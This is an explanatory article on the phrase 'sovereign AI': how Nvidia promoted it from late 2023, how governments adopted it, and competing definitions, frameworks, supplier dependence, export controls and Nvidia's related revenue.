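# "Sovereign AI": how Nvidia promoted the phrase and governments adopted it

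## Where the phrase came from and how Nvidia spread it

Sovereign AI is the idea that a country should produce or control its own artificial intelligence, with its own computing capacity, data, models and people, instead of depending on foreign companies. People disagree about how much of each a country needs for the label to apply. Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips bought for such projects, popularized the phrase starting in late 2023, and many governments then adopted it.

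A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs many calculations at once. Nvidia was long best known for selling GPUs to people who play video games, but the ability to do many calculations at once also suits AI, and most AI models now run on GPUs. "Compute" is the industry's word for the chips and data centres that train and run those models. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to process and produce language. Its makers need compute to train it and to run it each time someone uses it.

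"AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data centre built to train and run AI models. According to Gulf News (2024), Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang was already using the term in 2022, when he described raw data going in and intelligence coming out. The image matters to Nvidia's sales pitch because it implies that a country without an AI factory has to import intelligence.

### The idea before Nvidia

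Sovereign AI grew out of digital sovereignty, the older and wider idea that a state should control the data, networks and software it depends on. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) traces such claims back to 1998, when Indigenous nations in Canada asserted rights over their own data against the federal government. "Internet sovereignty" followed in a 2010 Chinese government white paper. Its core claim was that a country should rule the internet within its borders and process its residents' data there.

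The application to AI came later and mostly from Europe. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) dates the concept's rise to around 2020, in European policy debates about digital sovereignty and data protection. Early coverage and company statements used the older term, "digital sovereignty", for more or less what people now mean by sovereign AI. The German company Aleph Alpha was building language models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3, and Tech.eu reported its July 2021 funding round under the headline *Aleph Alpha aims to ensure European AI digital sovereignty, raises €23 million*. In January 2022, a German consortium that included Aleph Alpha and DFKI, the German AI research centre, started OpenGPT-X, a project to build large language models for Europe. DFKI put the budget at €19 million. Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, promised in the company's *Start for the European AI language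 model Open GPT-X* that the work would help secure "Europe's digital sovereignty".

Huang was also not the first head of a big technology company to make the case. *The rising tide of sovereign AI* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, credits Arvind Krishna of IBM with a similar call. Krishna wanted every country to have "some sovereign capability" in AI, including large language models, and urged the Indian government to set up national computing centres and common data sets.

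### The November 2023 earnings call

What changed in late 2023 was the size of the megaphone. Dale credits Huang with raising the concept's visibility, starting with Nvidia's earnings call of 21 November 2023, the quarterly session in which executives take investors through the results. (The call covered the third quarter of what Nvidia counts as its 2024 financial year, hence the title of MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*.)

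Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, raised the phrase first. Kress said many countries were "awakening to the need to invest in sovereign AI infrastructure". With computing capacity inside their borders, they could train language models on their own data and support local AI companies. As examples, Kress said Nvidia was working with India's government and with Infosys, Reliance and Tata, and that the French cloud provider Scaleway was building a regional AI cloud on Nvidia's chips. Kress called serving this market "a multi-billion-dollar opportunity over the next few years".

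Immediately before this passage, Kress said she expected sales to China and several other destinations to fall significantly. The US government had just tightened its export controls, which restrict the chips companies can sell abroad and who can buy them. Kress said growth in other regions would more than make up for the decline, but did not attribute that growth specifically to sovereign AI.

Huang then explained that older data centres store files and run many applications for many tenants, while an AI factory runs very few applications, perhaps only one, for what is basically a single tenant. He said countries were building AI factories because they had recognised that they must keep their own data and culture and develop their own AI. He named India, Sweden, Japan and France, and guessed that every major country would end up with its own AI cloud, meaning computing that its users rent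 over a network. Later in the call, in the line that others have repeated most, he said countries should not export their knowledge and culture "for somebody else to then resell AI back to them". He said they first had to create a national AI cloud, and that Nvidia could help.

Huang made the same case that month to Aude Durand, deputy chief executive of the French group iliad. According to *Sovereign Artificial Intelligence* (Everill, 2024), he attributed a second wave of AI adoption to the spread of AI into new industries and to governments' recognition that every country must build sovereign AI. Huang was speaking to a buyer, since iliad owns Scaleway, the French customer Kress had cited to investors.

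### Dubai, February 2024

Huang made the best-known statement of the pitch on 12 February 2024 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, an event with more than 4,000 delegates from 150 countries. He appeared on stage with Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for artificial intelligence, in a session called "Who Will Shape the Future of AI?". Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's own account of the event, records that Huang had by then met leaders in Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam over six months.

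Huang's message was that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. He told Al Olama, "It codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". A country that owns this production also owns its data. BusinessLIVE's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024), a Reuters report, quotes him more bluntly: "You cannot allow that to be done by other people."

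Al Olama asked how Huang would approach AI as the leader of a developing nation. "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard," Huang replied, adding that he would first turn the language and data of the country's culture into its own large language model. Caulfield gives no price. He presents the answer as being about building infrastructure, which fits the November call, where the first step had been a national cloud. In practice the two steps overlap, because training a language model requires compute.

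"We completely subscribe to that vision," said Al Olama, the minister, and he said this was why the UAE was "moving aggressively" on language models and compute. The same day Moro Hub, a cloud and cybersecurity company that belongs to the digital arm of Dubai's electricity and water authority, announced that it had agreed to build a "green" data centre with Nvidia.

At the same session, Huang also called worries about AI's dangers overblown and pointed out that governments had managed to regulate cars and aviation. He said that some interests, which he did not name, wanted to frighten and "mystify" people so that other countries would do nothing and rely on them. He did not address the export licences that Nvidia was then seeking with customers in China and the Middle East.

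### From Dubai to Berlin

Sixteen days later, Nvidia published an explainer on the phrase, which DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024) dates to 28 February 2024. The explainer, Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, defined the term as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Nvidia's business with governments predates the slogan. Lee wrote that the company had worked with them since 2019 through a programme called AI Nations.

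A 2024 Nvidia slide for investors showed a world map of sovereign AI efforts, with a caption about nations "awakening to the imperative" of producing their own AI. Kress had used the same verb on the call. Yew and colleagues print the map beside a 1942 map on which the oil company Esso charted oil's part in winning the war. They worry that companies selling "sovereign" factories, clouds and language models also get to decide what the word means.

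In February 2024, VentureBeat asked Huang why a country's AI has to sit inside its borders if the data is secure wherever it is. "There's no reason to let somebody else come and scrape your internet," he answered. He also mentioned the material in national libraries that nobody has yet put online, and said countries should turn that raw material into something of value for themselves. His answer was about who owns the data and who profits from it, which only partly explains why the AI has to be inside the country. Shilpa Kolhatkar, who ran AI Nations, gave a different reason that July, saying that the model behind ChatGPT had been trained mainly on Western data and languages, so other regions wanted models trained on their own. Kate Edwards, a consultant on geopolitics in the games industry, told VentureBeat that "sovereign" is "a dangerous term to leverage" because it implies nationalism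 and puts AI in the same category as nuclear weapons.

Huang continued to promote sovereign AI and criticised his hosts more directly. According to Dale, he told London Tech Week in June 2025 that Britain was the "envy of the world" for its AI researchers, then criticised it as the largest AI ecosystem without its own infrastructure. Dale thought the criticism "somewhat self-serving", given that the infrastructure would use Nvidia's chips.

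The largest push came in October 2026, when Huang toured France, Britain, Sweden and Germany. Basu (2026), in *Nvidia's global power play*, puts sovereign AI "at the heart" of his strategy. The tone varied a good deal from stop to stop:

- In France, where President Emmanuel Macron welcomed him to Paris, Huang announced investments in four startups and joked that he was the biggest venture capitalist in Europe.
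- In Britain he announced stakes in five more from the stage of a converted London church, shouting "I am giving you money!"
- In Sweden he unveiled a supercomputer with backing from the country's leading industrialists, and compared Nvidia's technology to a time machine that squeezes years of research into days.
- In Germany he told Chancellor Friedrich Merz that "there's nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive".

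Euronews (2026) reported on 19 October that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had warned that Germany was falling behind in the AI race. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the German government had signed an AI partnership with Nvidia at an investment summit in Berlin.

Huang closed the tour on 21 October with a speech to some 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists at Nvidia's conference in Berlin. "Europe's AI economy is starting, and it's accelerating," he said. *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (McHugh, 2026) contrasts his optimism with Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity, which is about 5%, compared with 75% for the United States. Huang proposed a ready-made data centre, delivered in something like a shipping container, which he said cuts setup time from months to days. *Nvidia DSX POD challenges traditional AI data center construction* (Tsai, 2026)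 reports the company's message that Europe must produce AI as well as consume it, which is close to its message in Dubai. Protesters briefly interrupted the speech with a banner telling Huang to "clean up" his business.

### Nvidia's changes of wording

By the time of the Berlin speech, Nvidia had removed the phrase "sovereign AI" from some of its own pages. A December 2025 copy of Caulfield's Dubai post has the headline "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI". By August 2026 Nvidia had shortened it to "Every Country Needs AI". Huang's quotations, none of which contained the phrase, are the same in both versions.

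NVIDIA also reused much of Lee's 2024 explainer, which still contained the phrase "sovereign AI" in a copy from March 2026. *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, which NVIDIA published around the middle of that year, repeats some of the explainer word for word but never uses the phrase.

| Where | Earlier wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai post, what Huang described | "sovereign AI" | "AI adapted for each country" |
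| Explainer, a reason nations build infrastructure | "control their own data" | "protect and use their data" |
| Explainer, section heading | "Why Sovereign AI Is Important" | "Why AI Capabilities Matter" |
| Explainer, what some countries buy | "sovereign AI clouds" | "AI clouds" |
| Explainer, what AI Nations helps countries build | "sovereign AI capabilities" | "their AI ecosystems and workforce" |

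The newer version of the post still recommends locally owned AI factories and models "subject only to local laws", and it praises an Indian project for keeping data and compute under national control.

Neither revised post gives a reason for the change, and Nvidia did not apply it everywhere. In August 2026, Nvidia still had a copy of a post about its 2025 conference online that opened with "sovereign AI". In October the company was using "sovereign" to sell products again. At the Berlin event it offered a "sovereign" package that combined its chips with a new family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters the maker publishes so that others can run and adapt them on their own machines. Briski (2026) announced the models under the title *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*. The phrase was gone from some pages and prominent on others, so it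 is hard to infer a settled policy.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and Kress became interim chief executive. Kress had introduced investors to "sovereign AI infrastructure" three years earlier. Nvidia's wording changed with its audience at the company's Washington conference in December, where Nvidia (2026) presented its next open models as a way to advance "U.S. technology leadership". Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, chose the slogan "own your own intelligence" for the headline. Huang had told governments in Dubai nearly the same thing.

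## What counts as sovereign AI

Nvidia's definition, from Lee's February 2024 explainer, requires a nation to produce AI with its "own" infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Its meaning depends mostly on the word "own", which Lee did not define. The definition does not address who makes the chips or whose law governs the machines and the companies that run them.

Lee's examples fit only a loose meaning of "own". One was a supercomputer that would train the first language model built natively in Italian. Its builder, Fastweb, was a subsidiary of Swisscom, which is mostly owned by the Swiss government. The machine would stand in Italy but run on American chips and software. The French example was Scaleway's cluster of 1,016 Nvidia GPUs, which also came with Nvidia's software. There may be nothing wrong with either project, but a definition that accepts both does not rule much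 out.

Nvidia filled part of the gap when it restated its advice in July 2026. *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) lists five elements: treating AI as an economic and security priority, building a workforce, training models on local data, supporting domestic AI companies, and creating locally owned AI factories. The list makes ownership explicit but still omits the nationality of the chips, which is unsurprising because Nvidia sells them.

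### Producing AI or deciding about it

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to act deliberately and make independent decisions about how it develops, deploys and governs AI. By that standard, a country could buy nearly everything abroad and still be sovereign, provided it could choose and change its suppliers. Having a large data centre of its own would not make it sovereign if one foreign company could dictate what happened inside it.

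Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes "harder" and "softer" notions of AI sovereignty. Under the harder one, every layer of a country's AI "stack" is domestic, from electricity and chips to models and applications. Under the softer one, the government accepts foreign suppliers but keeps some control and leverage over them. The HAI researchers think most countries cannot achieve the harder version, and they warn that the softer one may give governments a false sense of security because the suppliers keep the real leverage.

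Another problem with the harder version is that no country meets it, so it can't be used to distinguish one country from another. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that the United States imports critical minerals for chips, China relies on American semiconductor technology, and the European Union relies on American cloud companies. American firms design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them.

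Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, avoid this problem by treating sovereignty as a fraction. They would divide the computing power a country controls by all the computing power it uses, and do the same for the most advanced models of each generation. Both fractions range from 0 to 1. A country with one small data centre of its own and nothing else would score 1, so they would measure its total capability separately. They call these measures notional and have not yet calculated them for any country.

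Several related terms also cause confusion. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) credits Stanford HAI with the following distinctions. Data sovereignty concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data, and cloud sovereignty concerns where the servers are and who controls access to them. Digital sovereignty, which sovereign AI grew out of, is broader than either. Sovereign AI overlaps with all three and adds the models and the compute to train and run them.

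The distinctions matter because a company can sell one kind of sovereignty under the name of another. OpenAI, for instance, lets customers in Europe and Asia keep their data in their own region, which helps with data sovereignty. But its government customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying models, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026).

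### Four pillars and a formula

Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, offer the most worked-out framework. It has four pillars: data, compute, models and norms. By norms they mean building local languages, values and cultural priorities into AI. (Syed and colleagues, who borrow the framework, describe the same pillar as regulation, safety protocols and ethical guidelines. Even careful writers let these terms drift.)

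The paper then turns the pillars into a planning problem. Each pillar gets a score between 0 and 1 that rises with spending and then levels off. For data, the score is D = 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a reflects how much capacity the money buys. The sovereignty index is the sum of the four scores, weighted by the government's priorities. The score for models also gets a bonus proportional to data times compute, so a country with plenty of data but no compute gets no bonus.

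Separately, the government chooses how open to be, from 0 (cut off from the world) to 1 (fully networked). The benefits of openness flatten as it grows, following g·ln(1 + kO), while the cost of exposure rises in a straight line, pO. The best level of openness is then:

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty relative to openness, and λ is its sensitivity to risk. The constants g and k set the size and shape of the benefits, and p is the penalty for each extra unit of exposure. If the result is below 0 or above 1, the government chooses the nearer of those two limits. A government that cares more about sovereignty, or worries more about exposure, should open up less.

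Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete isolation or complete openness is rarely best, and that most countries should aim for "managed interdependence". The formula does not really establish this, because some values give an answer of exactly 0 or 1, and they have not measured the values for any country.

A bigger gap is that the index's compute score rises with spending on chips, regardless of who made them. A government that bought imported GPUs would therefore raise its sovereignty score, and its dependence would show up only in the separate cost of openness. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh and Sengupta apply a much stricter standard, counting chip fabrication as part of true AI sovereignty.

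Managed interdependence works better as practical advice than as a definition of sovereign AI, because the definition would cover almost any purchase that somebody manages. Singh and Sengupta want India to run AI for sensitive public services inside the country, write exit clauses into contracts with foreign suppliers and keep domestic fallbacks for critical work. Tabassi (2026), in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, also recommends managed interdependence, and warns that sovereign AI can turn into protectionism or leave governments with stranded investments.

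### Four tests

Even "compute sovereignty" is ambiguous. Stanford HAI notes that it can refer to the territory where a data centre stands, the nationality of the company that owns it, or the nationality of the chip supplier. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) adds a distinction between legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, and operational sovereignty, which depends on access to physical resources and the ability to coordinate them. It helps to pull these apart into four questions:

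- Location: are the machines and the data on national soil?
- Ownership: do they belong to the state or to a domestic company?
- Jurisdiction: can a foreign government use its own law to demand the data or restrict the machines?
- Withdrawal: does the system keep working if a foreign supplier pulls out?

The way sovereignty is measured can change how countries rank. The *AI Index* counts AI supercomputers that governments own or back, which is roughly a test of location and ownership. By 2025 Europe and Central Asia had 44 of these supercomputers and North America had 41. On that measure Europe looks level with the United States, despite having only a small fraction of its computing capacity.

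Here is how four common arrangements do. The last two rows assume that the model runs in a data centre with a domestic owner.

| Arrangement | On national soil? | Domestic owner? | Free of foreign law? | Works after a supplier withdraws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned data centre full of Nvidia GPUs | Yes | Yes | No, US export rules cover the chips | Yes at first, but hard to expand or replace |
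| US company's sovereign cloud | Usually | No, or only partly | No, or disputed | Doubtful |
| Foreign open-weight model, adapted and run locally | Yes | Of the copy, not the original | Mostly, apart from the chips and licence terms | Yes, but without new versions |
| Model trained from scratch at home on imported chips | Yes | Yes | Mostly, apart from the chips | Yes, but the next model may need more chips |

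The sovereign cloud is the hardest to grade because companies sell very different things under that name. It generally means rented computing that the seller promises to keep under a given country's law or control. Meinhardt and colleagues sort the American versions into three tiers.

In the first tier, the American company owns and runs everything and adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so it cannot read their data. But Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that these promises amount to an admission that American law still applies to the companies.

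In the second tier, a local company runs the cloud on American technology. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence group Thales, does this with Google's. The aim is to block foreign demands for data, including those under the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad. This arrangement improves protection against such demands, but it protects less against the withdrawal of American technology, since S3NS still needs Google's. AWS has a European version with EU-resident staff, but AWS owns it through German subsidiaries, and Meinhardt and colleagues judge its legal protection to be narrower.

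The third tier consists of clouds that the customer can disconnect from the seller's global network, and sometimes from the internet. Defence and intelligence agencies are the main buyers. These clouds should offer the best protection against a withdrawal of service, but Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of them are, and about whether European defence agencies are safe from an American "kill switch".

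The two kinds of model in the table, those trained from scratch and those adapted from someone else's open-weight model, leave a country in about the same position if a supplier withdraws. Either way, the country has a working copy but needs outside help to get a better one. Training from scratch does give it more say over the training data, and so over the language and values the model picks up. Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper, and Meinhardt and colleagues find that the dominant way to localize AI still relies heavily on American open-weight models. Counterpoint Research's *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026) separates "truly sovereign" models from "nationally branded" ones using 19 variables, which cover how developers built a model, who owns it, its language and its applications.

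### The objection: a different dependence

Critics of sovereign AI argue that a country that buys Nvidia's chips to escape dependence on foreign AI companies just becomes dependent on a different foreign company. Meinhardt and colleagues largely agree, finding that sovereignty products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence on these companies". Stanford HAI discloses that the first four have given it money, so its funding doesn't obviously explain the finding.

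Part of the dependence is technical. Developers program Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA, Nvidia's own platform, so moving to chips from AMD or Intel can mean rewriting a lot of code. AMD and Intel are American too, so a government that switched would still be subject to American export policy.

News reports often say that Nvidia powers 92% of sovereign AI models. The figure comes from the Sovereign AI LLM Index, which the market research firm Counterpoint published on 5 August 2026 (Einstein, 2026). According to Park (2026), writing in Korean for iNews24, Counterpoint looked at more than 170 models from 55 countries, excluding the United States and China, and found that developers had trained or run 92.4% of them on Nvidia chips. AMD had 4.1% and Cerebras, an American chipmaker, had 1.7%. Han (2026) gives the same total but says developers used Nvidia chips for both training and running the models,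 which would be a stronger finding.

The 92% is a share of models, so a small model counts as much as a large one. Showing that sovereign projects depend on Nvidia more than other AI projects do would require the same count for ordinary models. Benzinga's *Nvidia Powers 52% Of Sovereign AI Projects* (2026) reports a count by the think tank CNAS in which Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 52% of the sovereign AI infrastructure projects it tracks. This is compatible with the 92% because it counts infrastructure projects rather than models. In both counts, Nvidia is by far the largest supplier.

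A US rule has made the legal side of the dependence more concrete. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese AI companies had been using Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the rule that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. BIS is the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls.

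Under this rule, a government could own a data centre on its own soil, run it with its own staff, and still need Washington's permission because of who its customers are. Earlier US controls applied mainly at the point of sale, but they still caused disruption, such as delaying Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Martindale reports that GPU rental prices in Asia fell after the latest tightening, and that Nvidia was encouraging customers to run models on their own machines instead.

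Washington is also trying to sell more American AI abroad. On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan and three executive orders, one of them on exports. The administration wants to export American chips, cloud services and models together as a "full stack". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Nvidia and AMD among the chip firms in this stack, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud services and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind for models. Under the plan, the administration also aims to reduce America's own dependence on foreign supply chains.

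The export programme makes a sudden cutoff less likely, because a government that wants customers has a good reason to keep supplying them. But if relations soured, a country that had taken the whole package would have to replace several layers at once, since the same foreign government would have authority over all of them.

### What a supplier can take back

The best reply to the objection is that some kinds of dependence are much easier to exploit than others. A company can switch off a rented service within hours, and a country that subscribes to it can only wait for access to return. theCUBE Research's *Ecosystem Lock-Up* says that Anthropic's newest models were unavailable for 19 days in June 2026 after a directive from the US Commerce Department.

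Chips that a country has already installed and open-weight models that it has already downloaded are harder to take away. The American government can refuse to license the next shipment of GPUs, but it would have trouble recovering those already delivered. Likewise, a developer can stop publishing new models but cannot delete copies from other people's machines. Clancy and Naugle's comparison with air power applies here. They say that a country that buys foreign aircraft will always rely on a foreign partner in the supply chain, while one that borrows another country's airfield could lose access altogether. The country that bought aircraft would still have them if its partner stopped supplying it.

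This is a good argument for owning hardware and keeping local copies of models. The argument is strongest for a country that mainly wants to keep essential services running through a crisis and can accept the AI it already has.

The reply gets weaker over time, because chips fail and newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A country that wants to train larger models has to go back to the same suppliers, under whatever export rules then apply. The November rule also weakens the reply for chips that are already running, at least for data centres with large Chinese customers, because the rule concerns how people use the chips.

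Singh and Sengupta warn that a model that starts out sovereign can become dependent again through updates and connections to outside services. A country could refuse the updates, but its model would then fall behind those other countries use. Keeping up without foreign help takes skilled people, fresh data and compute, year after year.

Some of the limits are domestic, such as electricity supply. Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia GPUs, about the size of Scaleway's, needs between 1.57 and 2.35 megawatts of power, depending on the building's efficiency. They note that Bangladesh's national AI policy calls for buying GPUs centrally but does not specify how the country's unreliable grid will power them.

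## The argument for national AI and what its sellers earn

A country that wants to keep up in AI has to keep paying for it, so the case for national AI needs to justify a bill that comes back every few years. Many governments first heard that case from Huang. Pieced together from his speeches, it goes roughly like this:

1. A language model absorbs the language and culture of the text it learns from.
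2. A country should not leave that to outsiders.
3. Building its own AI is "not that costly".
4. So every country should build AI infrastructure.

NVIDIA quotes Huang stating the conclusion in its broadest form in a company post about cloud partners: "Every company and every country needs AI factory infrastructure". The first two premises are about models, but the conclusion is about data centres, so the argument needs another premise to connect them.

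### Do local models know more?

The first premise is true in a basic sense, since a model can't learn a language that is missing from its training data. But a government needs to know whether a model built at home does noticeably better than the leading general ones.

South Korea's favourite example is GPT-4's description of the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. According to Yew and colleagues, this contradicted the South Korean government's position and spurred efforts to build Korean models. The example shows that a foreign model can give answers a government rejects. It is weaker evidence about culture, because Japan does dispute the ownership. A Korean model that denied the dispute would be closer to official policy but arguably less accurate.

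The KMMLU benchmark is a cleaner test, with 35,030 multiple-choice questions in 45 subjects, taken from original Korean exams instead of translated from English. In early 2024, GPT-4 got about 60% of them right. HyperCLOVA X, which the Korean company Naver had trained on far more Korean text, got about 53%. Both models are long out of date, and most of the questions don't depend on anything specific to Korea. Still, the result suggests that general ability can make up for less training text in a language.

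By contrast, Yew and colleagues note that SEA-LION, a family of models from a Singaporean government programme, has won praise for beating leading corporate models on Indonesian languages. This may be because extra local text helps most where general models were trained on little of it. If so, Huang's first premise is stronger for languages with little text online than for languages like Korean or French.

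The second premise is a value judgement, so no benchmark can settle it. But building a model at home doesn't automatically keep outsiders away from it. Models learn partly from the work of annotators, who are paid to rank translations or label data, and developers often hire them through foreign platforms. Yew and colleagues cite hourly pay at one such platform, Scale AI, of $21.55 for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language. Scale has also cut off whole countries overnight without explanation. This arguably supports Huang's worry about outsiders, though the remedy would be to spend money on people, whereas his conclusion is about chips.

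### What "not that costly" buys

Whether AI is costly depends on what a country wants to build. The German-led OpenGPT-X project had €19 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million in GPU time, not counting earlier research and failed experiments. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Most governments could afford either of the first two amounts, so Huang is partly right about cost.

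In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Kress said the company's revenue opportunity per gigawatt of data centre had grown from roughly $18 billion with its Hopper chips to $25 billion with the next generation, Blackwell, and $40 billion with the newest, Vera Rubin. At the Hopper rate, a cluster like Scaleway's, which uses those chips and would draw roughly 2 megawatts, would bring Nvidia roughly $30 million to $40 million. The building, electricity and staff would cost extra.

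Nvidia also charges for some of its software. Developers can download NeMo, its toolkit for building models, for free, but Yew and colleagues point out that using it in a finished product requires a licence. Prices start at $4,500 per GPU per year, or about $4.6 million a year for a cluster the size of Scaleway's.

The leading companies operate on a much larger scale. Kress said the first phase of a campus in Portsmouth would support 4.25 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's potential revenue would be about $170 billion. That figure gives an idea of the spending a country would have to compete with at the frontier, though it isn't the price of one model, since the campus could serve many models and a huge number of users.

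"Not that costly" is therefore a fair description of a modest model in the national language, but badly wrong for a competitive one. But the modest model may not need much infrastructure either. A developer can take an open-weight model, which has already learned grammar, facts and some reasoning from other people's data, and pay only to train it further on local text.

The first version of SEA-LION was trained from scratch, but later versions start from open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Even Nvidia has applied the label "sovereign AI" to multilingual models it made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

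Running a model for millions of people still takes a lot of compute, but a country can rent it. Huang argues from language and culture that "every country should build AI infrastructure", which follows only if a country also has to control the machines. That may well be true for a country that fears a foreign supplier could cut it off. But that fear has little to do with language, and it doesn't obviously apply to every country. Small allies could share a data centre, for instance.

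Nvidia is also well placed to earn from the cheaper route. Kyal (2026) reports in *Nvidia postQ* that on 3 September the company announced it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Hugging Face runs the site where many developers publish and download open-weight models. A government that adapted somebody else's model instead of building an AI factory might soon be downloading it from a site Nvidia owned, and would probably run it on Nvidia's chips.

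### Nvidia's sovereign revenue

Alongside the multi-billion-dollar forecast of November 2023, Kress called national investment in compute "a new economic imperative", in a passage that Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* reproduces. The forecasts and results since then have mostly gone up:

| Date | What Nvidia told investors about sovereign AI |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | A multi-billion-dollar opportunity over the next few years |
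| May 2024 | Revenue could approach the high single-digit billions that financial year |
| August 2025 | On track for over $20 billion that financial year |
| February 2026 | Over $30 billion for the financial year that ended in January |
| May 2026 | Up more than 80% on a year earlier |
| August 2026 | More than tripled on a year earlier, and up 35% on the previous quarter |
| November 2026 | More than tripled on a year earlier |

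Sovereign AI accounted for about 14% of Nvidia's $215.9 billion in revenue for the financial year that ended in January 2026.

The 2026 updates are harder to use because they give growth rates without dollar amounts. AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings* records that sovereign revenue more than tripled, according to the call of 17 November. NVIDIA reported that its total revenue rose 103% to $115.8 billion in the same quarter, so sovereign AI was growing faster than the company as a whole. If sovereign AI's share of revenue a year earlier was near the annual 14%, it would now be around a fifth. That is only a guess, because the quarterly shares could have been quite different.

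In NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress introduced two new categories for data centre revenue, "hyperscale" (the giant cloud and consumer internet companies) and "ACIE" (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise). ACIE includes sovereign customers along with car makers, drug companies and banks. It brought in $37 billion that quarter, but the total doesn't show how much came from sovereign customers.

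Kress also didn't define "sovereign" when she gave the growth rates, but in August she said the sovereign business runs "primarily through the regional neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI computing. Her examples included Firebird in Armenia, Yotta in India and YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia. So the $30 billion doesn't measure government spending. Some of it may come from private companies that buy chips and rent them to other private companies in countries that promote sovereign AI.

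The growth rates also look odd together. If sovereign revenue was 100 in the quarter Nvidia reported in May 2025, it was a little over 180 a year later and, after rising another 35%, around 245 to 255 the following quarter. Kress said revenue in that last quarter was more than triple the figure from a year before, which must then have been about 85 or less. That would mean sovereign revenue fell by roughly 15% or more between the first and second quarters of the earlier year. It may have fallen, since a few large orders can account for much of a quarter's revenue, or Nvidia may have changed what it counts. Investors can't tell which without dollar figures and a definition.

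What Nvidia gets from these customers goes beyond the revenue. Google, Amazon and other hyperscalers design some of their own AI chips, and that threatens Nvidia's sales to them. On the May call, Huang described sovereign clouds and the rest of the second group as customers who want to buy finished systems and don't want to design anything. He said the vast majority of that group's inference, the work of running trained models, is on Nvidia hardware. Patience (2026), in *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, observes that Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" mainly as a revenue category, and that this is narrower than the policy idea, which can include independence from Nvidia itself. (Patience works for Futurum, a firm that advises technology companies, so this isn't the complaint of a habitual critic.)

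### Financing the buyers

Nvidia also invests in its customers. Basu puts its investments in Europe at roughly $10 billion, including the start-up stakes Huang announced on his October tour. Nvidia made $65.3 billion in net income in the quarter that ended that month, so $10 billion is about two weeks' profit.

Such investments may make demand for Nvidia's chips look stronger than it is. If Nvidia gives a start-up $100 million and the start-up spends $80 million of it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia reports $80 million in revenue. The sale is real, but it is weak evidence that anyone else would have paid for the chips. Basu reports that investors are asking how much demand would remain without this circular flow of money. The European investments alone can't explain Nvidia's revenue from sovereign AI, because even if all $10 billion came back as orders, it would equal only a third of one year's sovereign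 AI sales.

The guarantees that Nvidia offers to neoclouds may matter more. A neocloud usually has to borrow to build a data centre, and lenders usually want it to have a customer with a long contract first. Under the arrangement Kress described in August, Nvidia promises to pay for part of the capacity whether or not anyone uses it. The lenders then put up the money, and the neocloud buys Nvidia's chips. Kress said "We get paid twice", because Nvidia sells the chips and also takes a share of the rent above the guaranteed minimum.

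She stressed that Nvidia was not making loans and that independent lenders judged every deal on its merits. But the guarantee changes those deals, because Nvidia would bear part of the loss if customers failed to appear.

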